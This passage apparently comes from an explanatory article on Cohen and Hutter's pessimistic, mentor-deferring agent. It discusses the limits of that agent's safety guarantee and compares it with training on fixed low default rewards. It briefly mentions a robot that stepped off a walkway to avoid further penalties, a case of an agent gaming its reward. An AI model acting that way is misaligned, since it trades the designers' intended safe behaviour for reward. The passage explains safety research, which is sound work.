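The example with 0.5 and 0.9 shows the drawback of the guarantee. If nobody has ever used the better method, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably wait for the mentor to use it first. The theorem applies equally to new disasters and new cures. As the agent asks for help less often, the mentor has fewer chances to demonstrate something new.

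The guarantee has other limits, most of which Cohen and Hutter acknowledge. The agent can't be computed in practice unless its world models are very simple. One of those models has to be correct. The results on performance and requests for help hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes. The mentor has to be trustworthy, because the guarantee doesn't cover a disaster that the mentor causes. Cohen and Hutter also cite Gaskett's 2003 experimental finding that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

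The required pessimism can also be extreme. If an event's $w_E$ is one in a million, keeping its risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.99999999. An agent with that $\beta$ still has no meaningful guarantee against a complicated event with a much smaller $w_E$. This is partly unavoidable, since almost everything an agent does is new in some detail, and an agent that avoided all novelty couldn't act.

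A fixed low reward for unrated behavior protects much less than Cohen and Hutter's design. It carries no information about what an action will lead to, and it can even make a harmful action attractive, as it did for the robot that stepped off the walkway to avoid further penalties. Cohen and Hutter's agent can also hand control to the mentor when every plan looks bad, while a policy trained on low default rewards has to choose the least bad option by itself.
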